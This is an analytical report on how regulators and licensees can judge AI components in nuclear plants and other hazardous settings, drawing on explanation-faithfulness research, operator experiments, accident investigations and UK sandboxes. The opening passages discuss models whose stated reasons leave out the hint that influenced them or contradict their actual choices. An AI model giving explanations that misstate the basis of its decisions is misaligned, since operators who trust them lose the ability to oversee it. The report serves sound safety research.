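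Researchers also disagree about what the hint test measures. In a typical version, the hint is a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and researchers count the written reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the professor. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is fair, since any account of a decision leaves something out, but the omission still matters to an operator if the omitted factor would have changed the answer. If a model recommends delaying a pump inspection because a manager's note favoured the delay, the engineer needs to know about the note, even if every other reason is genuine.

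Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested stated reasons by whether they help someone predict what the model will do next. A model might, for example, judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A predictor then sees a similar patient, perhaps of a different age, and guesses the model's answer, once without and once with the explanation. The researchers measured what share of the predictor's errors the explanation removed:

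(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for instance, it has removed 30% of the errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. A model's own explanations were slightly more useful than those from a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests that they contain some information about the model that is not available from outside it.

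This is the best evidence that stated reasons are worth having. But in 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, every predictor made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it avoided active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to steer, so anyone who had believed its explanation would have predicted the wrong choice.

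Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are averages, which may not be enough for safety-critical uses that need worst-case guarantees. The benefit also varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes, so a licensee would need figures for its own application.

The predictors in this study were language models, and the results for people could be very different. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations improved a weaker language model's predictions by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, but improved human volunteers' predictions by only 2. The models answered a wider set of questions than the volunteers did. On the questions that both answered, the model's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, while random guessing would produce about 50% agreement.

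*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. The researchers asked language models to predict a classifier's labels on a set of texts, half of which the classifier had labelled wrongly. Always giving the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% without examples or explanations, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed little. The researchers then hid the names of the labels to prevent high scores without explanations, but the best "explanation" was one that simply revealed those names.

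Mayne and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they compare each predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation. But their study doesn't show how much an operator would gain. A vendor that offers automated tests as evidence that its explanations help people should have to repeat at least some of those tests with people.

### Operators who receive AI advice

There is little direct evidence about the people who run hazardous plants. Cho and Lee (2026) write in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* that AI models diagnose plant conditions well, but that there has been limited discussion of how to present their results to operators.

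Researchers have built realistic simulators, but they often recruit students to use them. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant, where four groups of 23 people received different levels of support. One group had an AI system to support its decisions. Most participants were chemical engineering master's students, and the average age was 25. In a related experiment, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), the AI system displayed the root cause of a predicted failure and the procedure to follow before the alarm sounded. Participants who accepted the suggestion acknowledged it and followed the steps.

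Researchers can test whether good advice improves performance by comparing groups with and without this kind of help, but they need to include some bad advice to find out whether people would reject it. A student may also follow a suggested procedure for lack of a better idea, whereas an experienced operator can compare it with similar events.

Experiments on nuclear simulators have the same problem. *AutoGraph* (2025), a paper on software for carrying out control-room procedures, reports an experiment with six graduate students on a simulator of a Chinese plant with two reactors. No participant left out a step when using a verification card that is common in nuclear plants. By the testing formula used earlier, up to 39% of such people could still leave out a step.

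The NRC has a better model for this kind of research, although its experiments were not about AI. Its Human Performance Test Facility ran three experiments, then a fourth with formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator to check whether the earlier findings held for people with operating experience. *Novices as models of expert operators* uses evidence from the same facility to examine when novices can stand in for experts. Researchers could study AI advice the same way, using students to find promising designs and a smaller number of operators to confirm them.

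In aviation, *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) examines AI that supports pilots as they work towards a decision, instead of only recommending an answer. This resembles the remedy from the apartment experiments, since a pilot who has already formed a view can more easily notice a poor recommendation.

Most of these experiments are also too short to show the loss of skill that can follow automation. A licensee can find out whether its staff are losing skill only by regularly testing them without the model, starting before deployment.

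### How much protection a human check provides

Many safety arguments rely on a person to check the AI, and the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The person is an independent layer of protection only if they don't tend to miss the same faults as the AI. For example, if a weld-inspection model and a radiographer each miss 10% of cracks independently, both will miss only 1% of them.

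But this figure is right only if a crack reported by either the radiographer or the model always leads to further review. If the radiographer makes the final decision after seeing the model's verdict, the result depends on how often the radiographer switches to that verdict. The table uses the switching rates from *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* for experienced participants with text explanations, who switched to wrong advice 36.9% of the time and to correct advice 51.1% of the time.

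| Initial verdicts | Share of cracks | Cracks missed in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both find the crack | 81% | 0% |
| Only the model finds it | 9% | 4.4% |
| Only the radiographer finds it | 9% | 3.3% |
| Both miss it | 1% | 1% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **8.7%** |

The pair would miss 8.7% of cracks, barely better than the radiographer alone. If the radiographer gave in to wrong advice 73.3% of the time, as participants without AI experience did, the pair would miss 12%, which is worse than having no model. These rates come from different people doing a different task, so they don't predict what radiographers would do. But they show that the benefit of a human check can disappear even when the person and the model are both good at the task.

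A licensee can keep most of the benefit by using the low-claim arrangement, in which the model can add a second reading but never cancel a reported defect. The safety argument then does not depend on the radiographer resisting a persuasive explanation. When there is no time for a second reader, such as when a fault develops quickly, the licensee needs evidence of how its own operators respond to wrong advice.

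### What a training requirement could test

A written exam on how neural networks work would be easy to set and mark, but the experiments give little reason to think that passing it would make anyone better at catching errors. A regulator could instead ask licensees to test what operators do with the model:

- **Predicting the model.** Operators see new inputs and predict the output. Half of the cases should be ones that the model gets wrong, so that knowing the right answer is not enough. The test matters most for staff who decide where the model may be used.
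- **Responding to advice.** Operators give their own answer, see the model's output and give a final answer. Some of the outputs are deliberately wrong.
- **Recognising unsuitable inputs.** Operators see some inputs outside the operating envelope, such as films of an untested steel, and have to say that the model's result doesn't count.
- **Working without the model.** Operators do the task unaided, and the licensee compares the results with those from previous years.

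In all four tests, the operators could also state how confident they are. If training raises their confidence much more than their accuracy, as the explanations did for Hong and Roth's volunteers, the licensee should change the training.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of operators who watch for attacks on drones, uses two measures to score responses to advice. The first is how often a person who was wrong accepts correct advice, and the second is how often a person who was right rejects wrong advice. In the table above, these were 51.1% and 63.1%. An operator who always agrees with the model would score 100% and 0%, and one who always ignores it would score 0% and 100%. A single accuracy figure could hide either habit, particularly if the model is usually right.

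The number of planted errors matters too. If a simulator session contains only three, an operator who accepts a third of wrong outputs has a 30% chance of rejecting all three. To show with 95% confidence that an operator catches at least 80% of errors, the licensee would need the operator to catch 14 in a row. That is feasible for weld films, where one case takes minutes, but not for reactor accidents, where one scenario can take hours. For reactor accidents, the licensee could pool results from several crews and make a claim about the group, provided the planted errors are varied enough to count as independent tests.

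People may also be more alert in a test than at work. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI advice in medical emergencies, used a simulated system that was right 75% of the time, so that it made enough errors to measure over-reliance but not so many that participants would stop trusting it. A model in a plant might be wrong only once in several hundred cases, and an operator who hasn't seen an error for months will probably miss more errors than an operator who has just seen three. Planting occasional errors in everyday work would give a more realistic detection rate. The licensee could do this safely with weld films by holding back the weld until someone has revealed the planted error. For a running reactor, it would have to use the simulator instead.

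American licensees already have much of the equipment they need, because the NRC has required access to simulators for operator examinations and requalification since it revised its rules after the Three Mile Island accident. They would still have to write scenarios in which the AI is wrong in a believable way. This requires knowing how the model fails, so a licensee that can't write them probably doesn't yet understand the model well enough to rely on its operators to check it.

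## What accident investigations show about missing understanding

Accident investigations show what happened when operators faced real errors rather than the ones planted in simulator tests. Investigators usually try to establish who knew what about the automation. In the accidents below, somebody generally had the missing knowledge, but it had not reached the people who needed it or been used in the relevant part of the design. The Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX accidents involved no machine learning, but they are relevant because people had to supervise automatic equipment without knowing what it was doing.

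### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the reactor cooling system at Three Mile Island Unit 2, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened automatically, as it should have. When pressure fell, the valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the indicator light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators believed the valve had closed, and the leak continued for more than two hours.

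The operators also cut back the emergency cooling, because the system appeared too full from a gauge reading and their training had taught them to avoid overfilling it. Other investigators called this operator error. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but did not accept this as the fundamental cause. It found that their training had left them unprepared.

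Operators elsewhere had already seen the same problem. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stayed open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, in an event that began very similarly. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor, recounts in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that coolant kept escaping there too. His crew stopped the leak without damage to the core. Eighteen months later, clear instructions based on the event had still not reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

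Useful information was also hard to find in the control room. A shift supervisor told the Kemeny Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights that showed the position of the emergency feedwater valves.

The NRC responded by introducing the shift technical advisor and requiring simulators. In 10 CFR 50.34(f), it also called for a direct indication in the control room of whether relief valves are open or closed. With such an indicator, operators no longer need to know how the light is wired. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, lists the missing position indicator among the accident's root causes and calls the "command to close" signal an inadequate substitute.

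An AI component can easily recreate this fault. Suppose the screen for the tank-cooling model described earlier shows "valve 80% open". If that figure is the model's command, the screen will still show 80% if the valve jams. A monitor that checks the command will also miss the problem. The licensee's engineers can prevent this by measuring the valve's position or the water flow.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

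The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down in normal flight, and again after the pilots had corrected it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

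Boeing's engineers could have traced everything MCAS did to a written rule, but the function changed during development. Boeing first intended it for rare high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. It later extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, so the same false sensor reading could move the tail about four times as far. Anyone who relied on an assessment of the earlier version would have underestimated the danger, even if they understood perfectly how the sensor failed.

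Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. A congressional investigation found that the company still expected pilots who did not know about MCAS to deal with its malfunctions, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The investigators also criticised Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond, Business Jet Traveler reports. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator test one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten and considered the result catastrophic.

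So the manufacturer had evidence against its own assumption. According to AirInsight (2020), investigators found that Boeing had dismissed or inadequately addressed internal concerns about MCAS. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) also blames "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which had certified the aircraft.

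Missing information in the manuals can't fully explain the crashes. In November 2018, after the first crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how pilots should respond to the symptoms, but the second aircraft crashed less than five months later. Pilots who know the right procedure still have to recognise the problem among several alarms and complete the steps while the aircraft is diving.

The US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about the operation and failure modes of any system that works a safety-critical flight control without a command from the crew. The Act also ordered an expert review of the assumptions that manufacturers and the FAA make about how pilots will respond.

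A nuclear licensee could ask the vendor of an AI component much the same questions. What can the component do without a command from the operator? Which sensors does it depend on? How long did real operators take to respond when it went wrong, and has anyone repeated the test since the component gained more authority?

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US accident investigator, used detailed recordings from the car to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

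Uber's software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". Developers normally use trained models for this task, and Uber almost certainly did too.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
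| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software recognises an emergency |

The software detected the woman early enough, but each time it changed her label, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions. One position is not enough to show which way somebody is moving, so the software treated her as stationary, or as a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the next lane. It never predicted that she would walk across the road.

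Uber had limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly it could increase the braking force. Within these limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop from 44 mph, so it would have had to start braking a little over two seconds before the impact. By then the software had been tracking the pedestrian for more than three seconds.

When the software detected the emergency, it did not brake for another second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime, but the car did not alert her until the second was over. The design also ruled out maximum braking if it could only make a collision less severe, not prevent it. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before the impact.

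The classifier's mistakes started this sequence, but the fixed rules around it made them dangerous. An engineer who knew those rules could have predicted that the software would handle an object badly if its label kept changing, even without knowing why the classifier mistook a woman and a bicycle for a car. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

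Uber already knew that pedestrians jaywalk. Its training course for operators used motorised dummies to simulate jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met them on the road. But the software design made no allowance for jaywalking. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff, but no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. This may be why nobody connected the operators' experience with the gap in the software.

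The operator probably knew enough about the system. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations, and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB concluded that neither her experience nor her knowledge of the system was a factor. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. More training on the software would probably not have helped. But Uber had stopped sending a second operator in each car about five months before the crash, and it rarely checked the video from inside its cars.

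The company had also set the car's original emergency braking, made by Volvo, to switch off whenever the company's own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are optimistic because they assumed perfect sensors. After the crash, engineers resolved the radar conflict by changing the frequencies and kept both systems running.

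Regulators changed little at first. The NTSB can only make recommendations. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads. These assessments were voluntary at the time. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for not creating a process for approving tests, even after the crash. Most early improvements came from Uber, which resumed testing with two operators per car and a top speed of 25 mph.

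### Two crashes with hands-free driving

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (March 2026) covers two more crashes, both involving Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, which steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. In early 2024, one car hit a stationary vehicle in San Antonio and the other hit two in Philadelphia, killing three people in total. Both cars were travelling at more than 70 mph at night, and neither the cars nor the drivers braked.

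BlueCruise's recognition of other vehicles is probably machine-learned, at least in part, but one of the most important limitations was again a deliberate rule. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow down for stationary vehicles, because Ford was concerned that it might mistake signs or bridges for vehicles and brake suddenly. The owner's manual warns about the system's limitations in general but does not mention this one, so even a driver who had read the whole manual would not know exactly when the cruise control would not respond, although Ford did.

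The car also had separate automatic emergency braking. According to the manual, it works up to the car's top speed but may perform worse at night. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to react to a stationary vehicle in such conditions. In Philadelphia, the sensors detected the stationary car only 0.4 seconds before impact, and the software's confidence level was too low to trigger braking.

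The NTSB states that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor in either crash. Good evidence shows that both drivers had stopped paying attention. The San Antonio driver looked at the road for about one of the last five seconds before the crash, after two warnings in the last half-minute. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and probably using her phone. But the investigators never established how familiar she was with BlueCruise. A driver who knew that the car would not slow down for a stopped vehicle might have looked up more often. The evidence shows that inattention was enough to cause these crashes, but it doesn't rule out that better information would have helped.

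The NTSB points out that drivers learn from repeated use which situations a system handles well, and may then stop watching. Their experience is a biased sample, because hardly any ordinary motorway trips include a stationary car in the lane ahead. An AI component could mislead nuclear plant operators in the same way if it works well every day but has never encountered the fault they rely on it to detect.

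Ford used a camera to check that drivers were watching the road. The system warned drivers after they had looked away for five seconds, but even a brief glance at the road reset the timer. As with Uber's tracking software, a reset erased the history that would have revealed the danger. The NTSB recommended that Ford's monitors also count short glances away over a longer period.

A Ford spokesperson told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". If the system worked as Ford designed it, the danger came from limitations that its users did not know about or did not take into account. A licensee that asks a vendor only about known defects could miss such limitations.

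NHTSA had been working on stricter rules for emergency braking before the crashes and issued them in May 2024. From September 2029, most new cars in the US will have to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. At higher speeds, up to about 90 mph, the brakes must at least activate. This rule improves the equipment so that safety depends less on what the user knows, as the valve indicator did after Three Mile Island. The NTSB has also recommended mandatory standards for monitoring drivers and for recording what driver-assistance systems do. In Philadelphia, the BlueCruise module had saved only two seconds of data before the crash, so investigators could not determine when a car ahead had changed lanes and revealed the stopped vehicles.

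### What accidents can't establish

Investigators study cases in which something went wrong, so their reports can't show how often the same circumstances cause no harm. Suppose nine out of ten operators involved in accidents did not know about a certain limitation of their equipment. If the same proportion of operators who never had an accident did not know about it either, these figures give no reason to think that ignorance made an accident more likely.

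To measure how much phone use raised the risk of a crash, the Tempe investigators would have needed to know how often operators used their phones on trips that ended safely. Uber's video checks could not show this because they were only occasional. They identified 18 operators who broke the phone rules in less than a year, but may have missed others.

Hindsight also makes an accident look easier to predict than it was. In the table for the Tempe crash, every change of label looks like a warning because the reader already knows how the sequence ends. With four possible labels, ten updates can produce more than a million sequences, and nobody could have predicted this one. But engineers could have predicted the type of failure, because the software's rules determined what would happen after any change of label. This is Hempel's kind of explanation, and Uber could have tested it before the crash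 by running the software on recordings of pedestrians and changing the labels.

The NTSB gives a less useful explanation of the labels themselves. It says the software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalking. This doesn't explain why the label switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and nobody could use it to predict which pedestrian the classifier would mislabel next, or how often.

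Uber's record before the crash would also have been weak evidence of safety. Its test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times. Even if every trip had been an independent test without a death, the record would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was no higher than about one fatal crash in 17,000 trips. Few of those trips can have included someone pushing a bicycle across the road at night, so the record was even weaker evidence of safety in that situation.

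Accidents also have several causes, and investigators have to decide which to emphasise. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the Tempe crash or made it less severe. Volvo's braking system would probably have done so too, and so might software that remembered the woman's earlier positions. So when investigators blame missing understanding, they haven't shown that more understanding would have been the best remedy. Reforms are hard to assess for the same reason. The NRC changed equipment, staffing and training after Three Mile Island, so the absence of a similar accident since then can't show which change mattered most.

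A correction that would have prevented the last accident may not prevent the next one. Uber ran its updated software in a simulation of the Tempe crash and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But its engineers already knew exactly what had happened, so the test was like retraining the weld model on a film it got wrong and then testing it on the same film. The result shows that the correction works in that case, but the engineers need new cases to find out whether it works more widely.

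Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its self-driving taxis in December 2025, after Texas officials said they had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. It happened again in Austin on 12 January 2026. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, concludes that the recall did not completely fix the problem. That seems right about the outcome, but the January incident may have had a different cause from the earlier ones. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

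## What regulators and licensees learned from trial cases

British nuclear regulators and licensees have examined proposed uses of AI before anyone applied to install them, in one regulatory sandbox in 2023 and another from September 2025 to March 2026. At the launch of the second, ONR told participants that a sandbox is not a short cut through the usual process or an endorsement of a technology. A sandbox may involve a digital or physical test environment, or just a table-top exercise. Both projects took place mainly in workshops, so they produced useful information about what a licensee would have to prove, but very little about whether a model works.

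### The 2023 pilot

ONR and the Environment Agency describe the 2023 pilot as the world's first regulatory sandbox in the nuclear industry. An expert panel proposed and scored possible uses of AI and chose two, because it expected to learn more from specific uses than from discussing AI in general.

One use was inspecting structures and components for defects. Human inspectors, with the help of modelling, find about 90% of defects. The AI system could act as an adviser, which recommends parts for inspection, or as what the participants called a supervisor. In the supervisor role, nobody would inspect a part if the system suggested that it needed no inspection. This role is much riskier because any defect the system missed would stay hidden.

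The other use was the robotic glovebox described earlier. A person could steer the robot's arms from a distance while the AI system pushed back through the controls to prevent a collision. Or the system could do the whole job while a person watched.

An industry forum paid Adelard to write mock safety cases for the workshops. Each one set out to show that the system was acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound, and relied on three claims:

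- The licensee has defined the requirements for the system well enough.
- The system meets the requirements at the start.
- The system will still meet them in the future.

For the glovebox, a requirement might be that the arms never break the containment. Comparing the arms' force with the containment's strength would support the claim about the start. To support the claim about the future, engineers would also need to consider how the motors age and whether someone might fit a stronger arm.

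The participants found the claim about the future difficult for the AI component itself, because small changes in its surroundings can greatly affect its performance. They made several recommendations:

- When a licensee moves a model to a new task, it should assume that the existing training data is inadequate unless it can show otherwise.
- Some tests that engineers would normally do at the factory may have to take place on site, where the lighting or temperature may differ.
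- The licensee should lock the model down and control any modifications. The participants thought that continuously learning systems were unlikely to be justifiable for safety purposes, and that they might challenge the guidance on the licence conditions for modifications and operating instructions.

The participants also wanted users to start with "a spirit of distrust" towards the AI system and challenge its output. They recognised that an operator may eventually have to justify overruling it. But an operator who has to justify every disagreement in writing will probably disagree less often. A licensee could reduce this problem by also asking operators to record their reasons when they agree.

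ONR considered it difficult to use machine learning as a primary argument in the safety case for the most important structures, although a model might help engineers understand the structures' safety margins. It thought AI and plant data might support the safety case more directly for less critical parts with well-known ageing mechanisms.

### Weld films in the 2026 project

The later project received a government award of about £250,000 (ONR, 2025). It covered four industrial applications, which ONR grouped into two use cases, weld inspection and waste handling. Participants clarified each proposal in a two-hour online workshop. They then chose the hardest questions in a half-day session and spent a day working on them together. They used the same three claims as the pilot.

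The weld system uses two static models. One sorts radiographs into "cleared" and "with defects", and the other decides whether each defect is acceptable or needs action. ONR's report describes two versions of the radiographer's job. In one, the radiographer reviews every radiograph with an actionable defect and periodically checks some of the cleared ones. In the other, the radiographer only samples the models' decisions. Safety depends more on the AI in the second version, because the model that grades the defects can also let a bad weld through.

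The target is to detect 90% of actionable defects with 95% confidence. Testers can support such a claim with a few dozen suitable films, but the target should apply to the two models together. If one model finds 90% of the actionable defects and the other grades 90% of those correctly, the system identifies only 81% of them. To reach 90% overall, each model would need a success rate of about 95%.

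Participants in the 2023 pilot did not think it possible to put a number on an AI component's reliability. The 90% target is compatible with that view if it describes the models' performance on a known type of film and the licensee doesn't assume that the same figure will hold in all conditions.

ONR says that 90% is the current industry standard, so the models would not have to be better than existing inspection methods. Suppose a site has 10,000 welds, of which 100 have actionable defects. A system or radiographer that just met the 90% target would miss 10 of them. The kinds of defects missed could be very different, though, because several radiographers will probably have different weaknesses, while a single static model might miss the same kind every time.

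Sampling would do little to catch these misses. If the radiographer checks 2% of the cleared films, the sample has only about an 18% chance of including any of the 10 bad welds. Sampling can show over time that a model is getting worse, but it is weak backup protection for an individual pipe. Later checks, such as a pressure test, would have to provide most of that protection.

ONR gives no current detection rate for the weld models, but it reports that the developers trained and tested them without any "normal" images. This may be enough to measure how many defects the models find, but not how often they would raise a false alarm on a sound weld. The false-alarm rate matters for the business case, because a radiographer who must read thousands of unnecessary films will save little time. ONR roughly estimates the benefit at £20 million for a typical new-build project.

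### Sludge and mixed waste

The waste use case came from Sellafield Limited and Nuclear Restoration Services, which manage old nuclear sites. It included one model for assessing sludge and another for sorting solid items.

The sludge model would help staff decide how much sludge to put in a storage skip. A camera films drops of sludge as they fall, and the model finds the edge of each drop. Conventional algorithms then use the change in the drop's shape to estimate how runny the sludge is. Qualified staff receive the estimate and make the final decision. The developers had not yet created the training data, but would probably do so by filming materials with known properties on a test rig.

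The preliminary target is for the model to be right about at least two drops in every set of three. This is a sensible use of repetition, because if two readings are close to the true value, the median of the three will be too. If the model is right about each drop 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right about at least two drops in roughly 90% of sets. But the errors may well not be independent, since poor lighting or a type of sludge missing from the test rig could make the model wrong about all three.

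Safety depends little on the sludge model if staff can judge the sludge another way, such as by watching the video. If they have only the model's number, they may approve whatever filling level it implies, which would give the model more influence than its advisory role suggests.

The sorting model detects specific items in mixed waste, a step that operators now do by eye. A gamma detector that doesn't use AI then checks the radioactivity of those items. Operators don't put any waste in the wrong category now, and the aim is to handle more items while keeping it that way. The model currently detects about 80% of the items it should.

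The detector protects well against one kind of error. If the model picks out the wrong item, the detector can reveal that its radioactivity doesn't match. But on ONR's description, it checks only items that the model has identified, so it would not catch an item that the model overlooked. How much this matters depends on what the model is looking for:

- If it is removing more radioactive items from low-level waste, an overlooked item could end up in a store that is unsuitable for it.
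- If it is removing low-level items from more radioactive waste, an overlooked item stays in a more protective store than it needs. This costs money but is much less dangerous.

ONR does not say which of these the model would do. In the dangerous case, an 80% detection rate would be far from the target, and the licensee would also need to measure the remaining waste.

| | Weld films | Sludge | Sorting |
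|---|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Detect 90% of actionable defects, at 95% confidence | Right about at least 2 drops in 3 | No waste in the wrong category, with higher throughput |
| **Reported performance** | None | None; no training data yet | About 80% detection |
| **Check on the AI** | A radiographer samples its decisions, or also reviews every actionable defect | Qualified staff decide how far to fill the skip | A gamma detector checks the items it picks out |
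| **Main gap in the check** | Most cleared films | Staff may have no independent estimate | Items the model overlooks |
| **Estimated saving** | £20 million per typical new-build project | £100–500 million | More than £400 million if developed and used widely |

ONR describes both use cases as part of defence in depth, in which several independent layers of protection must fail before harm occurs. It adds that in some of the applications, other steps in the workflow partly made up for the AI's possible failures. The gaps in the table show why a licensee should ask about each type of error separately, since a check can be completely independent of the model and still never be applied to the items the model got wrong.

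### What the project found about understanding

ONR recommends that operators know an AI system's basics, scope and weaknesses to help them interpret its outputs, validate them where necessary and recognise anomalous behaviour. It also warns that relying on AI could erode staff skills and awareness in the short and long term. This matters most when people make the final decision or have to take over when the AI is unavailable. Both apply to the sludge model, because staff will still have to fill skips when the camera breaks.

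As intelligent customers, licensees should develop the internal capability to assess AI systems. ONR expects more skill when the plant's safety relies more on the AI component. A licensee might therefore need only modest AI knowledge for the gamma-checked sorting model, but much more for weld models that make most decisions alone.

ONR's warning about suppliers' intellectual property is mostly a prediction. The weld system and the planned sludge system are both in-house projects, so the workshops gave little direct experience of a vendor refusing to share evidence. The concern is still reasonable, and ONR sensibly advises licensees to settle these matters early, since they have more leverage before signing a contract.

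ONR distinguishes deliberate changes after installation, such as an upgrade, from unintentional ones, such as a gradual shift in the data. Either can invalidate the licensee's evidence. ONR suggests an impact assessment to decide how much validation to repeat, since it doesn't think every change requires complete revalidation. For the weld models, replacing a computer screen might require no new tests, while new X-ray equipment would probably require many. Whoever makes this judgement has to know what the models are sensitive to, so the assessment depends on the understanding that the licensee is trying to build.

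ONR also suggests that licensees start with strict controls and relax some of them as they gain experience. During early sorting, for example, operators could count the items that the model wrongly picks out or misses. This is good advice for frequent errors, but a few months without a rare error is weak evidence that a control is unnecessary, and the licensee may be tempted to remove it on that basis.

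This wording is mostly advisory. It "would be beneficial" for operators to understand the system, licensees "should" develop their capability, and supplier problems "may" arise. The firmest statements are that licensees are ultimately responsible for safety and that legal accountability stays with the dutyholder, which was already true. ONR does not specify a test for operators, a minimum level of expertise or a list of documents vendors must provide.

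The report also carries a disclaimer that it is not a formal regulatory position. An independent regulatory team will assess any real application under the existing policies. The findings rest on limited information from the companies, which had little time to comment on the report. A licensee can use the report to prepare for an inspector's questions, but can't cite it as approval. The advice on operators is not binding, but a licensee that ignored it could still breach its licence conditions on training and qualified staff.

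### Trials by other regulators

The Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Regulatory Sandbox* (2025) recounts how the British pilot led to an international one in November 2024. The agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, now coordinates a longer project called RegLab, which runs until September 2027. The regulators supporting it include those of Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Spain and the United States.

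RegLab's first cycle considered a hypothetical AI system that monitors a plant's data in real time and reports anomalies. About 30 regulators, licensees, vendors and technologists met in Toronto in October 2025 for a workshop on the case, according to NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. They wanted AI systems to "show their working" in a measurable, auditable form. But according to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, they concluded that explainability alone is insufficient where safety implications are high and that layers of protection remain essential.

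Participants considered the example of a licensee using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. This could make the plant more productive but would leave less room for error, so the consequences could be serious if the model were wrong but its explanation convincing. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants therefore insisted on diverse and redundant barriers. They suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model, and preventing its use outside the conditions in its training data. They also found that technical justification remains a challenge.

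Britain's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has gone further in testing real products. Its sandbox, the AI Airlock, included OncoFlow, a system that recommends cancer treatments and explains how it reached its recommendations. MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) reports that clinicians in a survey called such explanations "extremely important" for trust. The survey is evidence of what clinicians want, but not of whether the explanations help them reject a bad recommendation. In the simulatability experiments described earlier, people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

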